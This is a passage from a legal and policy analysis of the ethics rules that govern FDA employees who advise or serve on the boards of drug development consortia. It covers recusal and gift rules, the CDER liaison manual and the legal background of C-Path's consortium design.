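The office argued that the conflict the Justice Department had identified was "more theoretical than real". An agency can refuse the assignment, limit it, or order the employee to resign from the board if a true conflict arises. The office also said that agencies generally approve board service only where the organisation's interests agree with their own.

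This argument is strong for a society of weather scientists but weaker for a nonprofit whose members need the agency's decisions. One organisation that commented on the proposed exemption raised a similar concern. It warned that some nonprofits were "dominated by corporate members" who might influence the federal employees on their boards, and it asked that agencies publish each such employee's role and term. The office declined because such an exemption has to apply automatically and cannot depend on an agency first posting a notice. That is a reasonable legal point, but it leaves each agency to decide how to address the commenter's concern.

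The exemption does not cover a convener organised as a commercial company, or shares owned by the employee or her husband. It also does not give the FDA authority to put anyone on a board, which the agency must find elsewhere. An agency may also attach conditions. Before 2013, some agencies that granted waivers told employees to stay out of the nonprofit's fundraising, or out of the agency's decisions on grants to it.

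Above all, the exemption leaves in place the director's fiduciary duty, which comes from state law. Suppose an FDA employee on a convener's board learns from colleagues that the agency's reviewers doubt the consortium's leading marker, just as the board is about to spend $2 million on it. A loyal director would warn the board, but federal conduct rules forbid an employee to allow the improper use of nonpublic government information to further a private interest. The exemption protects her from prosecution over the convener's finances, but it does not settle which duty comes first. She could leave the room, but the board would then lose her judgement on an important decision, and the other directors might guess why she left.

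### Pay, representation, gifts and jobs

Section 209 of the criminal code forbids outside organizations from paying federal employees for doing their government jobs. A convener therefore cannot add to the salary of an FDA scientist who advises it on official time, even if it expects nothing in return.

Section 205 forbids an employee to act, with or without pay, as someone else's agent or attorney before a federal agency or court in a matter in which the United States has a direct and substantial interest, except in the proper discharge of official duties. An agency toxicologist who joined a convener's board privately could not present the convener's qualification request to the FDA. Another exception covers unpaid work for certain nonprofits whose members are mostly federal employees and their families, so it would not cover a drug consortium.

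The impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502 (*Personal and business relationships*), requires an employee to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The rule covers her household's finances and her links to the parties, such as a close relative, an employer she left within the past year, or an organisation in which she is active. If her impartiality would be questioned, she must withdraw unless her agency decides that its need for her outweighs the doubt.

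However, this rule's specific triggers apply only to matters involving specific parties. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, a government summary, gives contracts, grants and licences as examples and excludes general rulemaking. A consortium's request to qualify its test probably counts, because it comes from a named applicant. General FDA guidance on validating kidney tests probably does not, even if it matters more to the companies.

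Under the gift rules, unless an exception applies, an employee may not accept a gift from a company her agency regulates, from anyone seeking official action from the agency, or from anyone who offers it because of her position. Meals, transport and hotel rooms count as gifts. Even when an exception permits a gift, the rules say she should consider declining it if accepting would look bad, for example because it would give the donor disproportionate access.

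The rules on travel to a consortium meeting are more flexible, since a separate statute lets an agency accept payment for travel costs from an outside body. The agency must first decide that the payment would not cause a reasonable person to doubt the agency's integrity. A convener can therefore pay for an FDA scientist's flight to a workshop if the FDA approves the payment, but the scientist cannot accept a ticket from the convener on her own.

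An employee who is negotiating for a job with a member company must withdraw from matters that would affect it, because section 208 treats a prospective employer's interests as her own. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also refers job-seekers to separate conduct rules, which can apply before negotiations start, for instance when an employee sends a company her CV. None of these rules applies to a scientist who hopes for an offer from a member company but has approached nobody.

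### One toxicologist, three invitations

It would be nearly impossible for an FDA toxicologist who works on kidney safety to become a paid director of a nonprofit that convenes a consortium. If the FDA assigned her to the board as part of her job, section 209 would forbid her to accept the nonprofit's fee. If she joined privately, section 208 would treat the nonprofit's financial interests as hers, and she would have to withdraw from FDA work that directly affected them, such as a grant to the nonprofit. She could not speak for the nonprofit before the FDA. Her department also requires advance approval for outside board service, and it could refuse if the recusals would keep her from a central part of her job.

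The convener might then offer her the same seat without pay. If she serves privately, section 208 would still apply, because it covers unpaid directors too. How often she would have to withdraw depends on what the convener itself stands to gain or lose. In *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a nonprofit does not acquire a financial interest in a policy by spending money to advocate it, and that a possible gain to a nonprofit's members does not by itself count as a gain to the nonprofit.

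The toxicologist could therefore work on general FDA guidance that would save eight member companies millions, as long as it did not directly affect the convener's income. But if the convener itself applied to the FDA to qualify a test, the impartiality rule would probably require her to step aside unless the agency authorised her to continue.

If the FDA officially assigned her to the unpaid seat, the 2013 exemption would remove the section 208 problem, but she would still owe the convener a fiduciary duty. The agency would also have to reconsider whether the Advisory Committee Act applies, because a board seat with real power over the consortium would help a plaintiff argue that the agency manages it.

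The third invitation, to act as an adviser, is by far the simplest. The Office of Government Ethics confirmed in 2013 that agencies could continue to assign employees as official liaisons, in positions without fiduciary duties, because these do not trigger section 208. Ethics officials would look at the position's powers and duties rather than rely on her title, since a "council member" may have those of a director. If she only advises, the law does not treat the convener's interests as hers.

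The employee's own interests and her family's still matter, because advising counts as participation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, applies the same principle to its own consortia. NIH's *Conflicts of Interest* treats partnership work as an official duty and bars staff from partnerships with organisations in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver or authorisation.

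### When outsiders advise the FDA

Most members of the FDA's advisory committees are outside experts who serve as special government employees, temporary staff who may work up to 130 days in a year. Section 208 applies to them too, but the test for a waiver differs from the one for regular staff. The agency may grant a waiver if the need for the expert's services outweighs the potential conflict.

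In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for these meetings, and 15 (about 3%) led to recusals. It granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven authorisations for members whose impartiality might look doubtful. Between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024, its cancer drug committee had more conflicts, with 57 recusals out of 673 invitations, and 24 waivers.

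The opioid committees' one waiver went to a member who owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. The meeting, in January 2025, concerned an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

These numbers could mean that conflicts are rare or that the FDA misses some. The agency relies on what members disclose about themselves. In 2019 it withdrew the guidance that explained how it judged financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement, although a 2012 law required such guidance. The FDA publishes waivers but not authorisations for members who may appear to have a conflict. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and explain its current method in the meantime,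 and the FDA's parent department agreed.

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, announced a stricter policy that would limit company employees' service as official committee members wherever the law allowed, because their membership represented "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views, and they could serve as members in rare cases where only a company employee had the necessary expertise.

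The policy may change less than it appears to. Federal law requires an industry representative on committees that advise on drug approval. The representatives on the opioid committees could not vote and were exempt from the conflict rules. In 2025, the FDA also convened five "expert panels" that it considers not covered by the Advisory Committee Act, and GAO did not examine them.

This policy differs sharply from the FDA's work with consortia. Makary considers a company toxicologist in a non-voting seat at a public meeting a threat to trust. In a consortium, the same toxicologist can be a full member and help decide in private how a safety test should work, with FDA staff advising. Section 208 does not apply to her there because she is not a government employee.

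The difference is partly justified. A committee often considers one company's drug, so a member's employer may gain or lose directly, while a consortium's work is meant to be precompetitive. But removing company employees from committees does not address companies' shared interest in a lenient safety test.

### Loyalty without money

The main objection to these laws is that they cover personal financial interests but not shared outlook or institutional loyalty. In 1970, for example, a member of the Federal Power Commission, which ruled on natural gas prices, had accepted a future job with the National Coal Association, a trade group. William Rehnquist, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel and later Chief Justice, concluded that the association had only a policy interest in promoting coal production, not a financial interest in the commission's gas cases. The association's income depended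 on its members' output, but he considered that connection too tenuous. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on his reasoning in 2006.

That commissioner had a job waiting, and many people would have doubted his neutrality. An FDA scientist, by contrast, may be attached to a marker she helped to develop even if she has no financial stake in it.

There are good reasons to limit a criminal conflict-of-interest statute to financial interests. Shares and salaries are easy to identify, whereas no prosecutor could define how much agreement with industry should be a crime. Experts also need contact with other experts, and in 2010 the head of the government's personnel agency argued that keeping federal scientists out of professional bodies made their advice worse.

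GAO cites a 2014 study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter of FDA committee members who had received waivers. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. The money may not have changed their votes, because companies may prefer to hire consultants who already like their products. Either way, the FDA could treat these ties as a sign of possible bias.

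But the law could do more about intellectual loyalty. In 2007 the FDA noted that the statute then governing its drug committees prohibited a waiver when a member's own scientific work was involved. The waiver tests that GAO described in 2026 contain no such prohibition. FDA regulations do let the agency remove a committee member for demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice. A similarly narrow rule for staff could prevent a scientist who helped a consortium develop a test from later reviewing it, and would be much easier to enforce than a general ban on sympathy with industry.

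The Justice Department's 1996 opinion was inconvenient, but it treated a director's loyalty to an outside body as a problem even when she personally gained nothing. The Office of Government Ethics took the opposite view in its 2013 exemption, reassured that agencies usually approve board service where the two bodies' interests agree. When a regulator works with the companies it regulates, such agreement can be a warning sign.

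Concerns about impartiality that the formal rule does not cover are mostly left to managers' discretion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor may withhold work from an employee because of such concerns, but does not have to. The supervisor may also be the person who sent the employee to the consortium.

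## What may an FDA scientist say and decide as an adviser?

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) has written rules for staff who work with consortia. They are in an internal manual, MAPP 4100.2, *CDER Staff Participation in Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* (2017). The manual creates the role of liaison, an employee whom CDER assigns to advise a consortium without running it or making its decisions.

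The agency released the manual in December 2016 (Brennan, *FDA's CDER Lays Out Rules for Public-Private Partnerships*, 2016), and it took effect on 3 January 2017. The drug centre recertified it in April 2023, updating only the forms, and the FDA still listed that version as current in early 2026. The manual binds only the drug centre's staff. Employees of the FDA's other centres who join the same consortium have to ask their own managers which rules apply to them.

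### From request to yearly review

Suppose a nonprofit convener wants an FDA toxicologist to advise its kidney group. It may approach her directly, but she cannot appoint herself. She takes the request to her supervisor, and if her office director is interested, she asks the convener to apply. A drug company cannot apply, because the manual requires the convener to be a nonprofit outside the government.

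On the application form, the FDA asks for the consortium's members, funding, governance and membership rules. The convener must also describe what it wants the liaison to do, how often the group will meet, whether the public may attend, and what the work should produce. Its representative then signs a set of assurances:

- Any membership fees will relate directly to the cost of the consortium's activities.
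- The work will rest on sound science and promote new tools for developing medical products.
- The convener will not suggest in its promotion that industry money buys access to the FDA or influence over it, or that the FDA endorses the convener, its members' activities or any product.
- The convener will comply with federal ethics rules on gifts, speaking fees, travel and job offers.
- It will publish the outcomes and proceedings of working groups, workshops and scientific meetings, and post regular updates.
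- It will let the FDA comment on its press releases.

The assurance about access stops a convener from advertising that a fee buys influence, but the convener may still state as a fact that FDA staff take part. A company that reads the membership list and the fee schedule could still infer that paying the fee buys influence.

The promise to publish proceedings could matter more, because outsiders now know little about what happens in working groups. The manual's list includes only outcomes, and the form adds the proceedings of working groups. But neither document defines "proceedings", so a convener could probably satisfy the form with a one-page summary.

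The office director and the centre's director then assess the request. They consider its relevance to the centre's mission, the likely benefit to public health, whether the opportunity is unique, the travel and staff time required, and any actual or apparent conflict of interest. The centre's director may consult ethics officials and lawyers, and must approve the activity before the centre commits any staff to it. The office director chooses the liaison. Before her first meeting, the toxicologist signs a form acknowledging the rules and discusses with her supervisor what she may not reveal.

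The scientist reports once a year, within two weeks of the start of the government's fiscal year. On the FDA's *CDER Public Private Partnership (PPP) Liaison Annual Update Form* (2023), she states what the consortium did, what it produced and whether her continued participation could create a conflict of interest. If there could be a conflict, she proposes a remedy, such as withdrawing from some activities. The office director decides whether the work still has value for the centre and whether she may continue.

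These checks are stronger at the start than later. Two directors examine the consortium before anyone joins it, but afterwards the centre depends heavily on what the liaison reports about herself. Nobody named on the form has to judge whether she stayed within the limits of her role. She must also report the convener if she suspects it has broken its assurances, which is awkward for someone who has worked with its staff for years. If the convener has broken them, the centre's director may end the FDA's participation, which is the only penalty in the manual. That would hurt a consortium whose members joined to hear from the FDA, but the agency would also lose its place in the research, so the penalty is hard to use for a small breach.

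### Permitted and forbidden advice

At meetings, the liaison may explain FDA regulations, guidance and practice. She may tell members how the centre currently thinks about a general scientific problem and which issues reviewers are likely to consider important. She may also comment in general terms on the relative strength of different types of evidence and point out a gap. Under the manual, she should consult colleagues so that she can describe the centre's thinking accurately, and bring them into the discussion if necessary.

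She may not:

- give specific opinions on the quality or quantity of evidence for a regulatory decision
- predict what an official review might conclude
- comment on a submission meant for the FDA's review teams
- advise on a particular company's drug programme
- reveal confidential or other non-public information
- take part in the consortium's financial or legal decisions, or give official opinions on how it should spend its money
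- use her government position to raise private funds
- hold any fiduciary role in the consortium.

The table gives an invented exchange about a new urine marker for kidney injury. Scientists from the member companies ask the questions.

| Question to the liaison | An answer she may give | An answer she may not give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is the evidence for our marker strong enough yet?" | "I haven't seen data from animals with healthy kidneys. Reviewers usually care about false alarms." | "Nearly. I expect them to accept it." |
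| "How many more rat studies do we need?" | "I can't give you a number. I can explain why results from several laboratories are more persuasive than results from one." | "Two more will be enough." |
| "Will you read our draft before we submit it?" | "No. The review team has to comment on that." | "Send it to me and I'll mark the weak parts." |
| "Has anyone seen this marker rise with a harmless drug?" | "I can't discuss other companies' files. Have you compared your own results with one another?" | "Yes, a company reported that to us in the spring." |
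| "Can we stop measuring creatinine in our current drug trial?" | "I can't advise on your drug. Please ask the team that reviews it." | "For your drug, I would." |
| "Should we pay for the rat study or the human one?" | "You have to decide that. I can explain which question each would answer." | "Put the money into the human study." |

The hardest distinction to maintain is between pointing out a gap in the evidence, which the manual allows, and judging the quantity of evidence, which it forbids. In a group that discusses many diseases, a general remark doesn't point to a particular submission. But the kidney group has only one marker, which it plans to submit to the FDA. If the liaison observes that nobody has tested the marker in healthy animals, she has followed the manual, but every company in the room will conclude that reviewers want such a test, which is much of what the companies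 came to learn.

That is arguably what the FDA intends. A liaison who could say nothing relevant to the marker would be useless to the group. Because the liaison may not give numbers or predictions, the reviewers can still decide that a study of the right kind was too small or badly designed without contradicting her.

The limits also apply outside the meetings. If the toxicologist writes a paper with the consortium, she needs the centre's usual clearance for publications. The FDA also requires the drug centre's staff to get authorisation before speaking publicly about its work or helping to plan an outside event.

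### The law behind the limits

The ban on discussing other companies' files rests mainly on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information from their work unless the law authorises it. Even an honest scientist can find the ban hard to obey. Suppose the toxicologist knows from a confidential file that a rival's version of the marker failed in people. If she steers the group away from the same mistake, the members may guess why, so she may have to say nothing while eight companies pay for an experiment she expects to fail.

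The manual also cites the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. The Act usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment. If the FDA were drafting a rule on kidney testing and the liaison described the draft to the consortium, eight companies could prepare their arguments, or press for changes, before the public knew about it. The manual therefore forbids liaisons from breaking the laws on communication during rulemaking and other administrative proceedings.

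Under 21 CFR 10.85 (*Advisory opinions* in the eCFR), anything an FDA employee such as the liaison says, or writes outside certain formal procedures, is an informal communication. It represents her best judgement at the time, but not necessarily the agency's position, and it does not commit the agency to anything.

Under the same regulation, anyone may instead ask the FDA for a formal advisory opinion on a matter of general applicability, which the agency must follow until it amends or revokes it. The requester must certify that the request includes all the relevant information they know of, including anything unfavorable to their case. The FDA cannot take enforcement action against someone who complied with the opinion unless an unusual situation poses an immediate and significant danger to health and the Commissioner personally approves the action. The agency keeps the opinions in a public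 file and accepts comments on them.

A consortium could in theory use this procedure to settle a general question about kidney markers. But it would have to ask in public, and the FDA may refuse if it cannot reasonably give an opinion or if the request covers one product and raises no broader policy issue. Published guidance has intermediate force. It does not legally bind the FDA, but employees may depart from it only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. The manual sets no similar condition for a reviewer who disagrees with a liaison.

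Another regulation, 21 CFR 10.95, covers FDA employees who help outside bodies set standards. Its definition of standard-setting includes testing methods and scientific protocols, so it could plausibly apply to a consortium that develops a kidney test. However, the drug centre's manual does not list it among its references. The regulation, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), is stricter than the manual in some respects. A private group that wants an FDA participant must let any interested person submit information and views without paying a fee, and must consider them. The standard must not be designed for the economic benefit of any company or group. The request, the approval and the background papers go into a public file.

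If a consortium had to meet these conditions, a patients' group or a company outside the membership could comment on the kidney marker before the FDA received it. The manual requires the convener only to tell the public what it is doing and what it has found.

In other respects, 10.95 is more permissive. For example, it allows the FDA to appoint a voting liaison to a standards group. The manual does not mention votes, but a liaison may take no part in a consortium's financial decisions, so she presumably cannot vote on its budget.

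### When the adviser must step aside

A successful consortium will usually send its results to the FDA, and the liaison may then be one of the few people at the agency who know the work well. Under the manual, an employee who also has a significant role in a submission directly related to the consortium may have to withdraw from the review, the consortium, or both. An annex adds that any of a liaison's ordinary work may be enough to justify withdrawing from the review. The liaison must promptly raise the problem with her supervisor. Her office director and the FDA's ethics staff evaluate whether she should withdraw.

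The manual gives no test for choosing between these outcomes, but the reasons for them differ. If the kidney group submits its marker for qualification, the toxicologist should stay out of the review because she would be judging studies she helped to shape. She could still advise the group on other work.

Leaving the consortium makes more sense if her office needs her to review a member company's drug and the company relies on the marker to show that the drug is safe. She would be reading confidential data on the question that the group discusses every month, and one careless remark could reveal it. If she has already advised the group for years, she may have to give up both roles, because she would bring the consortium's view of the marker to the review and would still know the company's data if she returned to the consortium.

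A liaison may continue to review submissions unrelated to her consortium. The centre's leadership sets the boundary between her work as a liaison and her work as a reviewer.

Unlike the manual, which uses "may", 10.95 flatly bars an employee who takes part in an outside standards group from later being the deciding official on that standard. However, the regulation defines the deciding official as the person who signs the ruling, so the toxicologist could apparently write the scientific analysis and have her director sign the ruling. The Commissioner can also waive the bar in writing when the FDA's direct involvement is in the public interest. The regulation's examples of suitable work include validating analytical methods for regulatory use, which is very close to validating a kidney marker.

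The FDA separates its staff much more thoroughly in formal hearings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), employees of the centre involved in a hearing may not discuss the matter privately with the Commissioner's office before the decision, unless the Commissioner designates them in writing as advisers. The manual requires no comparable separation between liaisons and reviewers. It even encourages the liaison to ask colleagues for their views, and some of those colleagues may later review the consortium's submission.

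The centre could presume that a liaison will not review her own consortium's submission, and record its reasons whenever she does. There is a good argument for allowing exceptions, because an agency may have only a handful of specialists in a subject like kidney toxicology. A rigid rule could leave the review to people who understand the marker less well, and who might therefore approve a poor test or reject a good one. This is a weaker argument for having no default. With a default and recorded exceptions, the centre would still have its specialists when it needed them, and outsiders could check how often it made an exception.

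### May she join the board?

The manual is inconsistent about board service. Its background section allows an FDA employee to serve in an official capacity as an officer or director of an outside organisation if her office director and centre director find that the service is in the agency's interest. She must also ask the FDA's chief counsel whether the agency has legal authority to assign her. But the policy section forbids the drug centre's staff to take part in any of a consortium's financial or legal functions or decisions, and an annex for liaisons allows official service only "if a federal statute expressly authorizes such service with the organization".

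Part of this is easy to reconcile because a director is not a liaison. The background section states that the description of a liaison's activities does not specifically bind directors, although they should keep the manual's principles in mind. The ban on fiduciary roles appears in the list for liaisons, so it need not apply to an employee whom the FDA has assigned to a board.

The ban on financial and legal decisions is harder to explain away, because it covers all the centre's staff. A director who followed it literally could not take part in most of a board's work, and the convener would gain little beyond having the FDA's name on its list of directors.

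Read literally, a sentence in the annex requires an express statute even for a liaison who only gives advice. The manual does not identify a statute that names any of the groups the centre's staff advise, so the centre seems unlikely to apply the sentence literally.

The wording resembles the Justice Department's 1996 position on board service, but the Office of Government Ethics had exempted nonprofit boards more than three years before the manual appeared. So the sentence may be left over from older ethics advice, although the FDA has kept it since 2017.

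### Can advice stay non-binding?

The FDA can legally ignore everything its liaison has said. According to the Pink Sheet, drug manufacturers' associations once called oral advice from one FDA employee "meaningless" when they opposed a change that they thought would reduce the agency's formal opinions to that level.

But a company planning a study that costs millions would be foolish to ignore this advice, because it is often the best available evidence of what reviewers will want.

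Under the manual, the liaison should find out what the centre thinks and pass it on, which makes the advice more persuasive. This is in tension with 10.85, which treats an employee's informal remark as her own best judgement. If the toxicologist has spent a week asking colleagues about false alarms, the companies have good reason to believe she is reporting more than a personal opinion.

The FDA's *CDER Liaisons to Official Compendia and Standards Development Organizations* (2016) requires liaisons to defend and promote the drug centre's positions and forbids them from putting their own opinions first. The FDA's agency-wide guide, *Development and Use of Standards* (2007), adds that a liaison's involvement does not mean that the FDA agrees with the resulting standard. The two rules are compatible, because a liaison can argue for the FDA's view and lose. But if the group adopts that view,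 the FDA will find it awkward to reject the standard later.

A consortium liaison does not formally argue for an FDA position, so the agency is freer to change its position later. But a permitted remark can still put as much pressure on reviewers as a careless promise. If the companies spent three years working on false alarms because the toxicologist mentioned them, a reviewer who now wants a study in older patients can expect complaints that the FDA has changed its position, and she may accept a moderately important gap in the evidence.

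Giving weight to earlier advice is not always bad. Companies would stop investing in new safety tests if reviewers ignored that advice, and advice that reflects a settled scientific view ought to be predictable. The danger is greatest when the liaison was wrong or the science has changed since she spoke. The companies then have no legal claim against the FDA, and patients cannot be sure that reviewers will feel free to correct the mistake.

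The manual regulates what a liaison says, but her silence creates a similar problem. If she listens to a study plan at six meetings and never objects, the members may assume that the FDA sees nothing wrong with it. She may have kept quiet because she thought a comment would come too close to judging the quantity of evidence. She could reduce this risk by regularly reminding the group that she is not reviewing its plans. Under the manual, liaisons should explain that their role is separate from the reviewers'.

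Giving the review to someone who never advised the group protects the decision better than such reminders do, because that reviewer has no earlier remarks to defend. A written record of the advice would help too, although it might make liaisons more guarded. The toxicologist's yearly form covers the consortium's activities and results but not the advice she gave. If the FDA later rejects the marker and the companies protest that its own scientist approved their plan, the agency may have to rely on her memory and the convener's minutes to find out what she told them.

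## How did these limits shape the design of drug development consortia?

C-Path's consortia follow a fairly fixed routine, which Woosley, then C-Path's president, set out in 2010. The companies sign a legal agreement and set up a coordinating committee. Working groups then share methods and results, with advice from American and European regulators. Finally, C-Path submits the finished method to the agencies for review. The companies pay fees for the research, and the regulators take part only as advisers.

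This routine has six main features, each of which fits one or more of the legal limits on regulators. The fit does not prove that the law caused the feature, so the table separates fit from causation.

| Feature | Limit it answers | Evidence that the limit caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nonprofit runs the consortium | Agencies may not found corporations to do their work without permission from Congress, and a 2007 statute restricts the FDA's partners to universities and charities | Weak, because C-Path was a nonprofit before the statute |
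| Companies pay and make the decisions | FDA staff may not raise private money or decide how to spend it | The manual for liaisons states the ban, but it came after the practice |
| Regulators advise without a vote | A director's duties conflict with an employee's, and an agency that manages a group may turn it into an advisory committee | Inference |
| The work is precompetitive | Staff may not reveal trade secrets or advise on one company's drug | The manual cites the Trade Secrets Act, but companies had their own reasons |
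| The consortium publishes its results | An agency should not give a few companies a private advantage | The manual requires publication |
| Reviewers who did not help make the method judge it | Advice does not bind the FDA, and an adviser may have to withdraw from the review | Partial, because an FDA regulation makes informal advice non-binding, but under the manual officials decide case by case whether an adviser must withdraw |

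The dates weaken several of these explanations. The FDA was already describing itself as an adviser to the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, not a member, in March 2006, according to Drug Discovery Online. The FDA manual that keeps staff out of a consortium's financial decisions took effect almost eleven years later, so it cannot have caused the original design. More likely, the drug centre wrote down what its staff were already doing and made it a condition for new partners.

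### Neutral ground

Only laws that already existed could have shaped the first consortia, and the founding agreement between the FDA and C-Path mentions none of those laws by name. The two sides signed this memorandum of understanding (FDA MOU 225-05-8000) in September and October 2005. It commits them to sign further agreements "as required by law" for each project, and it describes C-Path as a "neutral ground" where universities, companies and government can test ideas.

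The companies needed a neutral place to share data for practical reasons. *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid, 2010) says the drug industry had a "well-earned reputation for fierce competition" and showed no willingness to share data until the FDA launched its Critical Path Initiative in 2004. Woosley had an obvious reason to credit the initiative, since it led to his institute. But it is easy to believe that a company would not send unpublished results to a rival, or to the agency that would judge its next drug. A nonprofit that neither sells drugs nor approves them is a natural place to put such data, regardless of what the law requires.

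Consortia also limit themselves to precompetitive work because companies are unlikely to share work that would help a rival more than themselves, and because competition law makes it risky for rivals to discuss matters closer to their products.

The law better explains the regulator's place in the arrangement. In 2006 the Justice Department's opinion against official service on outside boards was still in force, so an FDA scientist would have needed a waiver or other special permission to become a director of C-Path, but not to advise it. The FDA therefore had a good reason to stay out of C-Path's governance, although the 2005 memorandum does not give this reason.

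### The 2007 statute

Congress gave these partnerships a specific legal basis two years after C-Path opened. Section 360bbb-5 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships*, lets the FDA sign collaborative agreements with outside bodies to carry out the Critical Path Initiative.

The outside body must be a university, a group of universities or a tax-exempt charity, so a drug company cannot qualify. It must have staff with biomedical expertise and satisfy the FDA that it can evaluate new methods. It must also be able to partner with a wide range of groups, including patients, insurers, doctors and manufacturers, and to raise money from governments, foundations and private individuals.

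Congress set a separate rule for company money. The FDA may sign an agreement only if its partner promises to refuse funding for the project from any organisation that makes or distributes products the FDA regulates. However, the partner can accept this funding if it assures the FDA in the agreement that no source of funding will influence the results.

C-Path made the promise in one sentence of a later memorandum, the FDA's *MOU 225-15-017*, which both sides signed in April 2015. The memorandum also states that it creates no "binding, enforceable obligations" for anyone, so the FDA presumably could not go to court to enforce the promise that allows C-Path to take company money. If C-Path broke that promise, the FDA could end the memorandum on 30 days' notice, but it would lose the framework for at least nine joint programmes that the memorandum lists.

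The statute also requires the FDA's parent department to report to two congressional committees every year on what the partnerships have done. It contains no rule on who may vote, what the partners must publish, or who should review the finished method, so those features of the consortia must have come from somewhere else.

C-Path, the convener, was already a charity by 2007 and had already signed up drug companies, so the statute seems to have approved an existing arrangement more than it created one. It did make that arrangement harder to change, because the FDA could not use this authority to work with a convener organised as a commercial company.

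### Who may found a convener?

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 makes it difficult for the FDA to set up its own research corporation, which might have been a simpler option. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations*, an agency may establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Congress passed the Act because agencies had been using corporations to do government business, which hid large sums from congressional oversight and left federal work subject to state law.

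A dispute over computer chips shows how an agency can break this rule while trying to follow it. Congress told the Commerce Department to set up a national semiconductor technology centre and operate it as a consortium with private companies. The department wanted an independent nonprofit to run the centre. It chose a committee, the committee chose trustees, and in October 2023 the trustees founded the corporation now called Natcast. In January 2025 the department agreed to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

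The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) concluded that the department had broken the law. The statute mentioned a consortium, but it did not authorise a new corporation. An agency may encourage private people to found one, but if it has too much control over the founding, the law treats the agency as the founder. The office considered three things in particular:

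- whether the founders had ties to the agency
- how far the agency supported the founding
- how much it contributed to the corporation's charter and bylaws.

Natcast did badly on all three. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the Commerce Secretary while the department was planning the corporation. The department also gave the trustees a 249-page guide with draft bylaws and a certificate of incorporation that was almost ready to file, and Natcast's documents closely resembled the drafts. The Act applies from the moment of founding, so it made no difference that Natcast was largely free to run itself afterwards.

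The opinion is the executive branch's reading of the Act, not a court ruling. The office also admitted that it had earlier told the department informally that the plan was lawful, though with strong warnings about the risk. An agency that relies on encouragement alone therefore can't be sure how far it can go before it violates the Act.

C-Path's founding seems somewhat hard to reconcile with this test. The 2015 memorandum states that the University of Arizona and the FDA created it. While the centre was still being planned, the Pink Sheet's *FDA Planning “Institute For Global Pharmaceutical Development” Consortium* reported that the FDA, the university and SRI International, a nonprofit research organisation, were forming it together. But the State of Arizona paid for the planning, and a university researcher, Woosley, became C-Path's head. Much would depend on whether FDA staff helped write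 C-Path's charter and bylaws, which neither memorandum establishes.

But the Act applies only to a corporation that acts as an agency. To decide this, the Office of Legal Counsel considers who created the corporation, what it does, where its money comes from and how far the government controls it. Natcast was going to distribute public money under a statute that gave the job to the Commerce Department. C-Path organises research and submits the results to the FDA, which can reject them. More than half of C-Path's funding comes from the government, according to its own slides, and this counts against it. But it does not seem to exercise any of the FDA's powers, so it would probably not be found to act as an agency.

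The 2007 statute authorised the FDA to sign agreements with suitable bodies but not to found them, so it would offer little legal support if the agency founded one itself. Congress did write the rules for another FDA partner, the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The foundation's statutory functions include setting goals and priorities, identifying related federal research programmes in consultation with the health department, and awarding grants to universities, companies, public-private partnerships and even the FDA (Reagan-Udall Foundation, 2025). This route is legally much safer, but the agency has to wait for Congress and accept its terms.

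The Control Act gave the FDA a good reason in 2005 to let a university and a state government take the lead. We can only guess whether the FDA's lawyers raised it.

### Did the Advisory Committee Act matter?

The design of C-Path's consortia also fits the Advisory Committee Act well. In *Food Chemical News v. Young*, the Act did not apply to the FDA's use of an expert panel because an outside federation had proposed the panel and chosen its members. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began in a similar way. According to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Collaborators*, C-Path set out to create the group, the health department gave its "official blessing", and three months later C-Path had signed up nearly a dozen drug companies.

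Under the FDA's own rule, as it appears in the eCFR, an advisory committee ordinarily has a fixed membership, regular meetings, an organisational structure and the defined purpose of advising the agency on a subject. The kidney group may well have had the first three, but a private body formed it and runs it, and its members can describe its purpose as research.

The two memoranda with C-Path, the 2007 statute and the manual do not mention the Act, so the documents do not support the conclusion that the FDA's lawyers designed the consortia to avoid it. The manual's references include the 2007 statute, the statute on government contracts and grants, ethics guidance on co-sponsored events, and the statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which federal laboratories do research with outside parties. The manual's instructions to staff are based on ethics and confidentiality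 law.

The wording of the 2015 memorandum is some evidence against the theory. Under the heading of consortia, it states that the FDA and C-Path "will jointly create and participate in activities" important to public health. The Act applies to groups that an agency establishes, so a lawyer worried about it would surely have crossed out "jointly create". Perhaps the drafters thought a group doing laboratory research was so unlike an advisory committee that they did not need to consider the Act.

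The Act may well have discouraged the FDA from running consortia directly. The FDA had been the defendant in *Food Chemical News*, and lawyers may give advice that nobody writes into a public agreement. But the founding documents more strongly support a simpler explanation, that C-Path wanted a neutral convener for commercial and scientific reasons and that this also happened to keep its consortia outside the Act.

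### Bodies where FDA staff do more than advise

If the law forced regulators into the role of adviser, they should have the same role everywhere. They do not.

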